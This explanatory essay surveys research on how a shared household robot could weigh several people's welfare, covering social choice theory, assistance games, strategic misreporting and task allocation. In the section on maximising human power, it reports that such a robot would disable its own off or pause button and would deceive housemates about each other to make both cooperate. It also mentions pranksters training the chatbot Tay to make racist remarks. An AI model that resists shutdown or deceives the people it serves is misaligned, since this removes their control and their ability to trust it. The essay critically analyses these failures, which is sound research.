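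Others have looked for an answer in measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse's proposal identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds the proposal inadequate as a normative argument. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares the utility in Harsanyi's theorem with an older kind, Franz Alt's, which is based on judgements about how much more a person prefers one thing to another. It proves that the two coincide in a setting where Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem for Alt's utility both hold. This could help Harsanyi, because strength of preference seems closer to welfare than a taste for gambling does. But the paper also concludes that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms must be very strong to make such different notions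 coincide, which is a reason to doubt that axiom.

The objection matters more for some versions of Cloos's robot than for others. Greaves's defence suits version 3.0, because happiness has no agreed unit. It is much weaker for version 1.0, where the robot reads well-being from a monitor and so has a separate quantity to use. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add up readings on the health scale only if the users' own choices between risks follow that scale, and a smoker's choices, for example, probably do not.

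### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's argument also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. In the bedroom lottery, both Rosa and Tom believed that her room had a 30% chance. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a robot whose principals, the people it acts for, have different beliefs.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always divides the cake evenly, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects

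$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$$

Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot cannot carry out the policy by looking at the cake and then maximising a sum with fixed weights. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's $1-r$. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it all to Alice scores $30r$, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Bob therefore gets everything if $r$ is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if it is above 2/3, and they share the cake if it is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still expect at most 20, so no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

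The solution is to shift the weights towards the person whose beliefs predicted the observations better. In simplified notation, after the observations $o$ the robot chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] + w_2P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o, a]$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that person $i$'s beliefs gave to those observations (given what the robot had done so far), and $E_i$ is the expected utility according to that person's own beliefs. Start with equal weights and suppose the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, and the robot gives her the cake. The factor of 0.9 was there from the start, because Alice's expectation for the whole policy already gave 90% of its weight to what happens if the cake is red. A robot that waits to see the cake and then applies equal weights has left it out.

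Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, with each person's prospects judged by that person's own beliefs, if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights. When everyone has the same beliefs, $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are always equal, so the weights never shift and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The rule can have drastic effects over time. Suppose Alice thinks that each week's cake has a 60% chance of being red rather than green, and Bob thinks 40%. After one red cake the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot still divides the cake evenly. If the second is red too, Alice's weight rises to 0.69 and she gets the whole cake. If 60 of the first 100 cakes are red, her weight is more than 3,000 times Bob's. Bob then gets no cake unless a long run of green ones follows, because he was slightly wrong about the colours, which don't matter to him.

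This seems a bad way to promote well-being, because a poor prediction doesn't reduce Bob's need for help with his fever. The gain in the original example is also partly illusory, since Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 only because their beliefs contradict each other. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, one of them gets 30 and the other gets 0, whereas an even split gives them 40 in total. Anyone who used the same probabilities for both people would choose the split.

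The rule makes more sense for Critch's purpose, which is to help people or nations agree to share a machine instead of building rival ones. One of his examples is a couple buying a domestic robot, who might otherwise end up with separate robots that work against each other. The owners must accept the policy before they know who is right, and each will find the bet attractive. But the theory assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, in which case she should want his information. Many household disagreements are like this, and the robot could resolve them by telling Alice what Bob saw.

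A welfare-maximising robot should therefore use its own best estimate of the facts for everyone, which means the weights are fixed again. It will sometimes have to overrule people's beliefs. If Tom is certain that herbal tea will cure his pneumonia, a robot that followed the shifting rule would calculate his utility from that belief and might bring him tea. The Utilibot would use medical statistics and call a doctor. Most people would want that, but they might be less happy if it overruled their beliefs about which friends are good for them.

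### Maximising what people are able to do

Another approach avoids utilities altogether. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that maximises people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. The robot needs a list of possible goals, such as being in a particular room, and a model of how a person with a given goal would behave, including their mistakes, but it does not try to learn what anyone wants.

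For each person $h$ and each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates the probability $V_h(g)$ that the person would reach the goal if they had it. With the recommended settings, the person's power is

$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^2$$

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has a power of 3 bits, the equivalent of three yes-or-no choices. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, each between two different goals, there are four goals in total, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the power is 0 bits.

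To combine people's utilities, the robot tries to minimise the total of $2^{-W_h}$ across people. For someone with $k$ certain options, this term is $1/k$, so losing an option raises the total more when a person has few. Suppose Rosa and Tom have eight options each. If the robot takes one from Rosa, it must give Tom at least two more to make up for it. If Tom had started with 16, it would have to give him at least seven more. If each has only two options, nothing the robot gives Tom can make up for reducing Rosa to one, because her term alone would then be 1, which was the previous total for both of them.

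This protection of a person's last choice is weaker in a larger household. If a lodger also has two options, the total for three people is 1.5. Taking away Rosa's choice and giving Tom and the lodger five options each lowers the total to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the robot would do it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula from a list of axioms and states the general condition. It replaces $2^{-W_h}$ with $2^{-\xi W_h}$, where a higher $\xi$ means more aversion to inequality. One person's last choice is then safe from any gain to $k$ others who start with one bit each if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. The example above uses $\xi = 1$, which protects Rosa's last choice from gains to one other person. Protecting it from gains to ten others would require a $\xi$ of about 3.5.

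Because every $V_h(g)$ is a probability between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having very large utilities. This avoids one difficulty in comparing people's utilities, but the designer still has to assume that a bit of power is worth the same to everyone and decide what counts as a separate goal. If tea in the blue cup and tea in the red cup count as two goals, someone who can reach the cupboard has a bit more power than if they count as one.

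There is little experimental evidence. Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. Any open square could be the human's goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without any information about that goal. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but an experiment with only one human could not test how the robot treats inequality. The 2026 paper adds no experiments.

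*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that leaving someone out of a robot's objective can harm them even if nobody intends it. The researchers trained simulated assistants to increase a user's empowerment, measured by how much the user's actions influence what happens later. The assistant moved boxes around a grid that the user shared with a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated grids. The bystander followed a fixed policy, so the study does not show how people would react. It also did not include an assistant that counts both people's empowerment.

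Other predictions come from calculations on simple models. The robot would offer people a limited number of options, because those who make mistakes choose badly from a long list. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks twice in the 2025 calculation and once in the 2026 version, which accounts more fully for the loss from delay.

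Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help, and might even disable a pause button. It could also deceive people. Heitzig and Potham describe a game with the same structure as the kitchen without the robot's help, in which each person cooperates only if they expect the other not to. If only one cooperates, that person has a 1/3 chance of reaching their goal and the other is certain to reach theirs. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance. The robot therefore does best by convincing each person that the other will not cooperate. In the kitchen, it would tell Rosa that Tom won't clean and tell Tom that Rosa won't, so that both clean. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating false beliefs, but say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable when they increase people's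 power overall. The penalty seems essential for a robot that Rosa and Tom have to live with, because they will eventually tell each other what it said.

A drawback of this approach is that the robot's objective does not directly include how people feel. Tom's headache affects the objective only if it keeps him from doing something. A robot that gave him ten new ways to spend the evening would score well even if he wanted none of them and would have preferred company. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot starts without knowing people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones they seem to have. This would make the approach more like an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing it at the start.

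## Learning what people want when they may misstate it

Every rule for combining utilities needs the utilities as inputs. The robot can learn them by asking people or by watching what they do, but both methods rely on people being honest. Someone who has a robot to herself has every reason to be honest with it, but two people who share one may have reason to mislead it.

### One person and a shared goal

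*AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot share a reward function, which the robot has to infer from the human's actions. If the robot misunderstands what she wants, she gets less of it, so she benefits from making her wishes clear.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with building blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The human adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block −1.

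Suppose that she wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the tall one. She puts her block at the side. A simple robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly start at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time, since the order of the two blocks makes no difference to her. The robot's new probability for the wide shape is therefore

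$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human could not have prevented this, because putting her own block on top would have led the robot to assign the tall shape a probability of 1.

A better robot considers that she may be trying to inform it. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have put her block on top, which would have removed all doubt at no disadvantage to her. If she puts it at the side, she must therefore want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning leads to the best possible play in games where every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the human's payoff.

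The newest theory still assumes one human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who meet repeatedly while the human's preferences change. Its algorithms run in a reasonable time and, in the long run, guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. Assistance is therefore a hard problem even when neither party has a reason to mislead the other. The paper's suggested extensions include longer interactions and an assistant with private information, but not a second human.

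### Two people who share a robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a short workshop paper expanded later that year, extended the model to several humans. The robot maximises the total of everyone's utilities, but each person cares only about their own, so the robot and the people it serves no longer share a goal.

In the earlier example, three evening plans are worth (11, 1), (5, 5) and (7, 4) to Rosa and Tom. The first has the highest total, 12. If Tom claims the second is worth 8 to him, its reported total becomes 13 and the robot chooses it. Tom then gets 5 instead of 1, but the true total falls from 12 to 10.

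The same problem arises when the robot learns by watching people. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, each person first gives a demonstration, a sequence of actions that the robot observes. The robot infers what people want and then acts to maximise their total well-being. Rosa can mislead it without saying anything false, by behaving as if she wanted something else.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

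A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard severely limits what even a cleverer way of using the demonstrations can do. Gibbard calls a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Under such a procedure, Rosa could choose her best strategy without considering what Tom might do.

A procedure is straightforward if each person always has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. In 1973 Gibbard proved that, if people may have any preferences, every straightforward procedure without chance either has at most two possible outcomes or lets one person dictate the result. His 1978 theorem covers procedures that use chance. Subject to a technical restriction, every straightforward procedure is then a lottery over procedures with only two possible outcomes and procedures in which one person alone chooses from a set of lotteries.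 Fickinger and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to demonstrations as well as votes, since a demonstration is also a strategy.

The robot could therefore offer Rosa and Tom two plans and take a vote, tossing a coin if they disagree. It could also toss a coin and let the winner choose from all the plans. In both cases, Rosa and Tom each do best by answering honestly. But if the robot weighs three or more plans against one another, for example by comparing reported totals, it cannot give everyone a strategy that is always best.

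Fickinger and colleagues consider the permitted procedures unacceptable, which seems too harsh for a household. With the three evening plans, Rosa would choose the first and Tom the second, so the coin toss gives an expected total utility of 11, when the maximum is 12. The loss can be much larger with other utilities, but many people who share a television already take turns to choose.

The theorem also assumes that people may have any preferences. Suppose instead that everyone has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Rosa's ideal is 22°C, Tom's is 18°C and the lodger's is 19°C. If the robot sets the middle value, 19°C, Rosa cannot raise it by asking for 30°C, and asking for less than 19°C would make things worse for her. Fickinger and colleagues reject this solution for general use because preferences over real tasks often have several peaks.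 For example, Rosa might want the vacuuming done early in the morning or late in the evening, and hate it at noon.

### Computing a misleading demonstration

People might still be honest if it were too difficult to work out a good lie. Fickinger and colleagues show that this is no protection against manipulation of a widely used family of learning methods. Their example is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for the reward function that makes them most likely. The robot describes each demonstration $\tau_i$ by its features, such as the time spent in each room. Let $\phi(\tau_i)$ be the totals of these features. The method produces a robot whose expected totals match the average of the demonstrations:

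$$E[\phi(\text{robot})] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i)$$

A robot that learned to control the heating in this way would copy the average of the temperatures that people set. If Rosa sets 22°C and Tom 18°C, it chooses 20°C. To get 22°C, Rosa has to set the dial to 2 × 22 − 18 = 26°C. In general, a person who wants the robot to have the feature totals $\phi_i^*$ should give a demonstration whose totals are as close as possible to

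$$N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \ne i} \phi(\tau_j)$$

With a thermostat this takes one subtraction. In a house, a demonstration also has to be physically possible, since Rosa can only enter a room from one next to it. The researchers' method works out how often she should take each action in each place at each moment. It requires her movements to fit together and minimises the squared distance from the target. A computer can solve such a problem in polynomial time, which means that the work does not explode as the house gets larger. (Getting close to the target is only a stand-in for maximising her reward, and the workshop paper accordingly calls the result an approximate best response.)

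Tom can use the same method. Suppose the dial runs from 14°C to 30°C. If they keep responding to each other, Tom ends up at 14°C and Rosa at 30°C, and the average is 22°C. Rosa gets exactly what she wanted because her preferred temperature happens to be the midpoint of the dial's range.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of 5 by 6 squares, with three features and 40 time steps. One simulated human, whose weights on the features were (0.9, 1, 0), could mislead the robot. Her best behaviour depended on whom she shared the robot with. Honesty was best when the other human's weights were (1, 0, 0), but a misleading demonstration was better when they were (0, 0, 1).

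The simulated human knew the robot's algorithm and the other human's demonstration, which was always honest. Real housemates would know less, but they could still exaggerate, which requires no computation and moves the average in the direction they want.

### What honest demonstrations leave out

Even if people are completely honest, the robot can't learn everything it needs from their choices. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options, worth (0.6, 0.4, 0) to one person and (0, 0.4, 0.6) to the other. Suppose the options are curry, pasta and fish, and the people are Rosa and Tom. Pasta is nobody's favourite, but it is best for the two of them together, with a total of 0.8 compared with 0.6 each for curry and fish. If the robot watches each of them cook for themselves, it sees Rosa make curry and Tom make fish, which is also what it would see if they both hated pasta.

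This problem does not arise with one person, because the robot should choose the option she likes best. The workshop paper proves that a robot which watches one reliable person and then acts has no regret, meaning it loses nothing compared with the best option. With several people, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some utilities. In the example, it is 0.2 per dinner. To avoid this loss, the robot has to learn people's second choices and how much they like them.

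### Making a lie costly

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. If Rosa has to live at 26°C while the robot is learning, she may prefer to set the dial honestly. In their model each person chooses a demonstration to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + E[R_i(\text{robot})]$$

The first term is what the person gets from the demonstration itself, and the second is what they expect from the robot afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how much the first matters relative to the second. If $\beta$ is zero, demonstrations are just messages and Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

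Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $r_{\max}$ in each step. Fickinger and colleagues state that every procedure is then straightforward if $\beta > r_{\max}$. The idea is that someone who gives a misleading demonstration loses at least 1, multiplied by $\beta$, and gains at most $r_{\max}$. If rewards are not whole numbers, the condition is $\beta > r_{\max}/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best.

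This reasoning works only if the robot takes one step. In their model it acts for $T$ steps, so it could bring the person up to $T \times r_{\max}$. With a limit of 1 per step and 40 steps, a lie that loses 1 could gain 40, and a $\beta$ of 2 would not prevent it. For whole-number rewards, the safe condition is therefore $\beta > T \times r_{\max}$.

The correction matters in a household because people want a robot that will work for them for years. In the dinner example, Rosa loses 0.2 each time she cooks pasta instead of curry, and she can gain at most 0.6 from the robot's choice of one dinner. If she would have to cook pasta every evening to mislead the robot, four evenings of demonstrations are enough to keep her honest, because she would lose 0.8. If the robot will then cook 100 dinners, she could gain up to 60, so the same guarantee takes more than 300 evenings, and she would do most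 of the cooking herself. These are worst cases, and people may well be honest without the guarantee.

A smaller $\beta$ can still help, as Fickinger and colleagues show with a vote among three people on three options. The option with the most votes wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose Rosa's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other people votes for her second choice while the other votes for her third. If Rosa votes honestly, the three options tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. A person can gain by lying whenever their second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible utilities.

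Now let $\beta = 1$, so that each person also receives the option they vote for, as when Rosa eats what she cooks. The lie still gains her 0.067, but she loses 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 by eating her second choice, so she votes honestly. Lying now pays only if

$$u_2 - \tfrac{1}{3} > u_1 - u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of her first and second choices. That is true of one ninth of possible utilities. The longer version of the paper accordingly reports a fall from 1/3 to 1/9. The workshop version instead gives 1/9 as the share in which people can gain by lying when they announce a vote but not when they demonstrate it. By the conditions above that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, so the longer version appears to be right.

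In the gridworld, the human who could mislead the robot became honest when $\beta$ was above 100, and total welfare rose significantly. This threshold is of little use for predicting what happens in other settings. The researchers' solver weighs the person's reward against a squared distance between feature totals, so its $\beta$ is on a different scale from the $\beta$ in the theorems.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences. That is probably true, but consequences encourage honesty only if they fall on dishonesty in particular. If Tom needs help with something embarrassing and the robot learns only from what he does in front of Rosa, he has to embarrass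 himself to be honest.

Their last proposal has the robot learn second choices too. It repeatedly lets each person pick an option and carries it out only if that person has not picked it before. Once Rosa has picked curry, she can gain only from pasta or fish, so she picks pasta next. Each person's first pick scores 1, their second 1/2 and their third 1/3. The robot then chooses an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. It may also stop early and pick any option at random, which happens half the time overall. Since people prefer rewards sooner, this gives them a reason to start with what they like best.

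Fickinger and colleagues prove that the highest possible total is at most a constant times $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times the total this procedure can expect, where $M$ is the number of options. When there are many options, this is a much better guarantee than the ratio of $M$ that comes from choosing at random. The procedure helps little in the dinner example, where curry and fish each score 4/3 and pasta scores 1. The robot cooks pasta about 30% of the time, slightly less often than if it had chosen at random. The robot learns that pasta is everyone's second choice, but not that it is a close second.

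### Paying people to be honest

Economists have a well-known way round Gibbard's theorem if people can pay money. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, charges each person for the loss that their presence causes to everyone else. If $a^*$ is the option with the highest reported total, person $i$ pays

$$t_i = \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(a) - \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(a^*)$$

In the example with three evening plans, suppose that the utilities are in pounds. If both people are honest, the robot chooses the first plan, worth £11 to Rosa and £1 to Tom. Rosa pays £4, because without her Tom would have had the second plan, which is worth £4 more to him. Tom pays nothing, because Rosa would have had the first plan anyway. If Tom claims that the second plan is worth £8 to him, the robot chooses it, but he has to pay £6 because Rosa's utility falls from £11 to £5. The second plan is really worth £5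 to him, so he ends up with −£1, whereas honesty would have given him £1.

The method works because nobody can change the first term of their own payment. The rest of each person's payoff is their own utility plus everyone else's, so each person wants the robot to maximise the true total.

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, adapt this to people who cannot put a figure on their costs. Their system asks each person to compare pairs of options, estimates the costs from the answers and then calculates the payments. With a limited number of questions, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, but the most anyone can gain by lying roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples. The researchers tested the system numerically on a local electricity market in which a grid operator pays households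 to change when they use heating or do laundry.

That setting suits VCG because the operator has a budget and its customers already pay for electricity. VCG suits Rosa and Tom's house less well, for two reasons. First, it measures utility by what people would pay. If Tom is much poorer than Rosa, losing £6 may reduce his well-being far more than it would reduce hers, so the plan with the highest total in pounds may not do the most good.

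The second difference is that nobody outside the house can take the money. If Tom received Rosa's £4, he could claim that the second plan is worth 6.9 to him. The robot would still choose the first plan, by 12 to 11.9, but Rosa would pay him £5.90. To keep Tom honest, the money would have to leave the household, which would leave the two of them with less money overall.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions another payment scheme, Bayesian truth serum, which uses payments to encourage honest answers to subjective questions when nobody can check the answers. This scheme would also require the people in a house to pay or be paid for telling their robot what they like.

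### Learning from several people without payments

Most recent work on honest feedback concerns language models. Developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and the system learns a reward function from their choices. The same mathematics applies to a robot that learns from Rosa's and Tom's comparisons.

A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for such methods that don't use payments, which they consider often impractical. They show that one dishonest person can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the person changes the result by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

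They also use Gibbard's theorem to show that, in the worst case, a strategy-proof method with $k$ people achieves at most $1/k$ of the highest possible welfare, which is half for Rosa and Tom. The worst case occurs, for example, when the method always follows one person and the others want the opposite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by making an extra assumption. Their method estimates how much each person cares about each feature and takes the median across people, so an extreme report has little influence, as with the middle temperature. It then chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as people answer more questions, and welfare approaches the highest possible level as the numbers of people and answers grow.

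Two people are far too few for that last guarantee to mean much. The extra assumption, that the robot can adjust every feature independently of the others, is also a problem for a household. It might be true of the temperature and the lighting, but it is false of the robot's time, since every minute it spends on Tom's room is a minute it can't spend on Rosa's.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a system that makes a series of choices, each between two options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One strategy-proof approach is to hold a vote on each choice, using any rule under which an extra vote never counts against an option. Since a vote shows only which option a person prefers, nobody can gain by exaggerating. Another is to pick a person at random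 and do what they want.

This result seems to conflict with *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which reports that people can gain by misreporting in ordinary RLHF. The paper explains that pooling everyone's comparisons works like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled feedback becomes strategy-proof if people answer without random errors and the system later faces the same mix of questions.

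The difference probably comes from how the system uses the answers. If the robot uses all the comparisons to find one winning dish, Rosa can improve curry's chances by falsely claiming that a rival dish is worse than everything else. If the robot only chooses between two dishes, and follows the votes on that pair, a false answer about fish and pasta just makes her less likely to get the one she prefers.

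Votes don't record how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. They then used real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses to calculate the loss. The loss was limited in all four datasets because such extreme disagreements did not arise. The calculation assumes that people's recorded choices were honest, and does not test whether following a randomly chosen person would make them more honest.

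A household vote can easily go badly. Suppose, as in the first mopping example, that Tom and the lodger would each gain 1 if the robot mopped now, and that Rosa would expect to lose 16 because of the risk of a fall. The vote would still be two to one for mopping, so the robot should not put this question to a vote. It can estimate the risk from medical statistics and its own observations, as the first version of the Utilibot does, and these are much harder for a housemate to distort than a questionnaire. Voting or taking turns is better suited to choices like dinner, where nobody can check people's stated preferences and a poor choice does little harm.

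## What research on cooperating robots can and cannot supply

Cloos hoped that research on teams of robots would help the Utilibot to take account of a second person. His source was the journal version (2003) of *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* by Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn (2002). The survey is mainly about robots that interact socially with people, but it begins with robots that forage, sort objects or push boxes together. Many of these robots' designers took social insects as their model. Fong and colleagues describe insect societies as anonymous groups "in which individuals do not matter". They argue that robots need different models and techniques for the societies of humans and many other animals, where individuals matter because they form relationships and alliances. They add that a robot has to treat someone as a distinct individual once it becomes part of that person's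 life. Cloos's source therefore gave a reason to doubt that methods for robot teams would work for Rosa and Tom.

Engineers also had more formal methods by then. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, studied which robot should do which task. Kalra, Zlot and colleagues (2005), in *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, reviewed teams of robots that assign tasks by auction. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 studies task allocation under harder conditions. For example, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares methods for robots that cannot communicate reliably, and *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) covers robots whose rewards depend heavily on one another.

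### Utility as fitness for a task

In this research, "utility" usually means how suitable a robot is for a task. Gerkey and Matarić define the utility of robot $R$ for task $T$ as the expected quality of the work minus its expected cost:

$$U_{RT} = \begin{cases} Q_{RT} - C_{RT} & \text{if } R \text{ can do } T \text{ and } Q_{RT} > C_{RT} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Quality might be the accuracy of a map, and cost the battery power needed to make it. A robot with a quality of 20 and a cost of 10 is as suitable as one with a quality of 15 and a cost of 5, because quality minus cost is 10 for both. Gerkey and Matarić note that researchers also call this number fitness, which is a less misleading name here than utility.

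Fitness does not measure anyone's well-being. A robot may be very fit for mopping when Rosa is about to cross the floor. The designer could include her risk of falling in the cost, and Gerkey and Matarić warn that leaving out relevant effects can be catastrophic. But the formula never gives a negative number, so a task that would badly hurt Rosa scores 0, the same as a task the robot cannot do. The Utilibot needs the negative half of its health scale to distinguish between the two.

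Subtracting cost from quality also means something different when people are involved. For a robot team, both belong to the team. If the quality is Rosa's clean floor and the cost is the noise that wakes Tom, subtracting one from the other is an interpersonal comparison.

Yang's 2023 survey, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, which also covers trust and human needs, still describes each robot in a team as estimating the utility of taking an action.

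Even fitness is hard to measure consistently. *Robot-Task Suitability in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) compares twelve ways of scoring simulated robots, such as cranes and bricklayers, for tasks on a building site. Ten use fixed formulas and two use a language model. The formulas often ranked different robots first, with an agreement rate of 43% for lifting, where a crane is the obvious choice, and 18.5% for laying bricks. Two formulas that measure how closely a robot's abilities resemble a task's requirements almost always gave a robot a lower score when the task became easier. When the researchers paraphrased the task descriptions, the language model kept the same best robot for 63% of tasks with one kind of prompt and 40% with the other.

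Weiner and Korpan conclude that the methods' scores do not share a calibrated scale. They did not have the robots carry out the tasks, which would be one way to find out which scores are right. No such trial can put Rosa's and Tom's well-being on a common scale.

### Assigning tasks

Suppose that two robots have to do two tasks, and that their fitness for each is as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
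|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 9 | 7 |
| Robot B | 8 | 1 |

The optimal assignment problem is to choose who does what so as to maximise

$$\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, w_j\, U_{ij}$$

where $U_{ij}$ is robot $i$'s fitness for task $j$, $w_j$ is the task's priority, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if the robot gets the task and 0 if it doesn't. Each robot does one task and each task gets one robot.

With equal priorities, giving A task 1 and B task 2 scores 9 + 1 = 10. Giving B task 1 and A task 2 scores 7 + 8 = 15, so it is the better assignment. A is better at both tasks, but B is almost as good at task 1 and nearly useless at task 2.

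The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, always finds the best assignment. Gerkey and Matarić ran it on a 700 MHz computer and solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second. Many robot teams have used a simpler greedy rule, which picks the robot and task with the highest fitness, removes both, and repeats. Here it would give A task 1 and leave B with task 2, for a total of 10. The greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best total.

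If the team members are robots, only the total of 15 matters. Now suppose the members are two people, Rosa and Tom, the "tasks" are a morning hour and an evening hour of a robot's help, and the numbers measure each person's own well-being. The assignment with the highest total gives Tom the morning and Rosa the evening. Rosa receives 7 instead of 9, and she may object.

She could question whether Tom's points are comparable to hers. Giving Tom the morning instead of the evening gains him 7 points and costs her 2. If one of his points represents less than 2/7 as much well-being as one of hers, the robot has chosen the worse assignment. For a team of robots, an engineer can avoid this problem by measuring everything in minutes or units of energy.

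She could also lie by reporting that the evening is worth only 1 to her. The reported totals would then be 10 if she gets the morning and 9 if Tom does. She would get the morning hour, worth 9 to her, and Tom would be left with 1, so the true total would fall from 15 to 10. Any report below 2 has the same effect. Robot A has no interest of its own in task 1, so its designer has no reason to expect it to misreport.

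A robot can also be assigned a task without its consent, whereas Rosa can move out or refuse to share the robot. Tom might win her agreement by cooking her dinner, if the dinner adds more than 2 to her utility and cooking it takes less than 7 from his. Both would then be better off than if she had the morning, but the assignment formula does not account for such offers.

Finally, if the numbers are the same every day, Rosa gives up her first choice every day. A robot team loses nothing when robot A always does the task it is less suited to, but a housemate in Rosa's position may reasonably find this unfair, even if she accepts that the total is higher.

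The method transfers much better if the tasks come from Rosa and Tom and several robots do the work. Say Rosa has fallen and Tom wants tea. The fitness $U_{ij}$ is how well each robot could do each job, and the priority $w_j$ is how much the job matters. The algorithm uses these to decide which robot goes to whom. It does not determine that a fall matters more than tea, so the designer has to take the priorities from somewhere else, such as the Utilibot's health scale.

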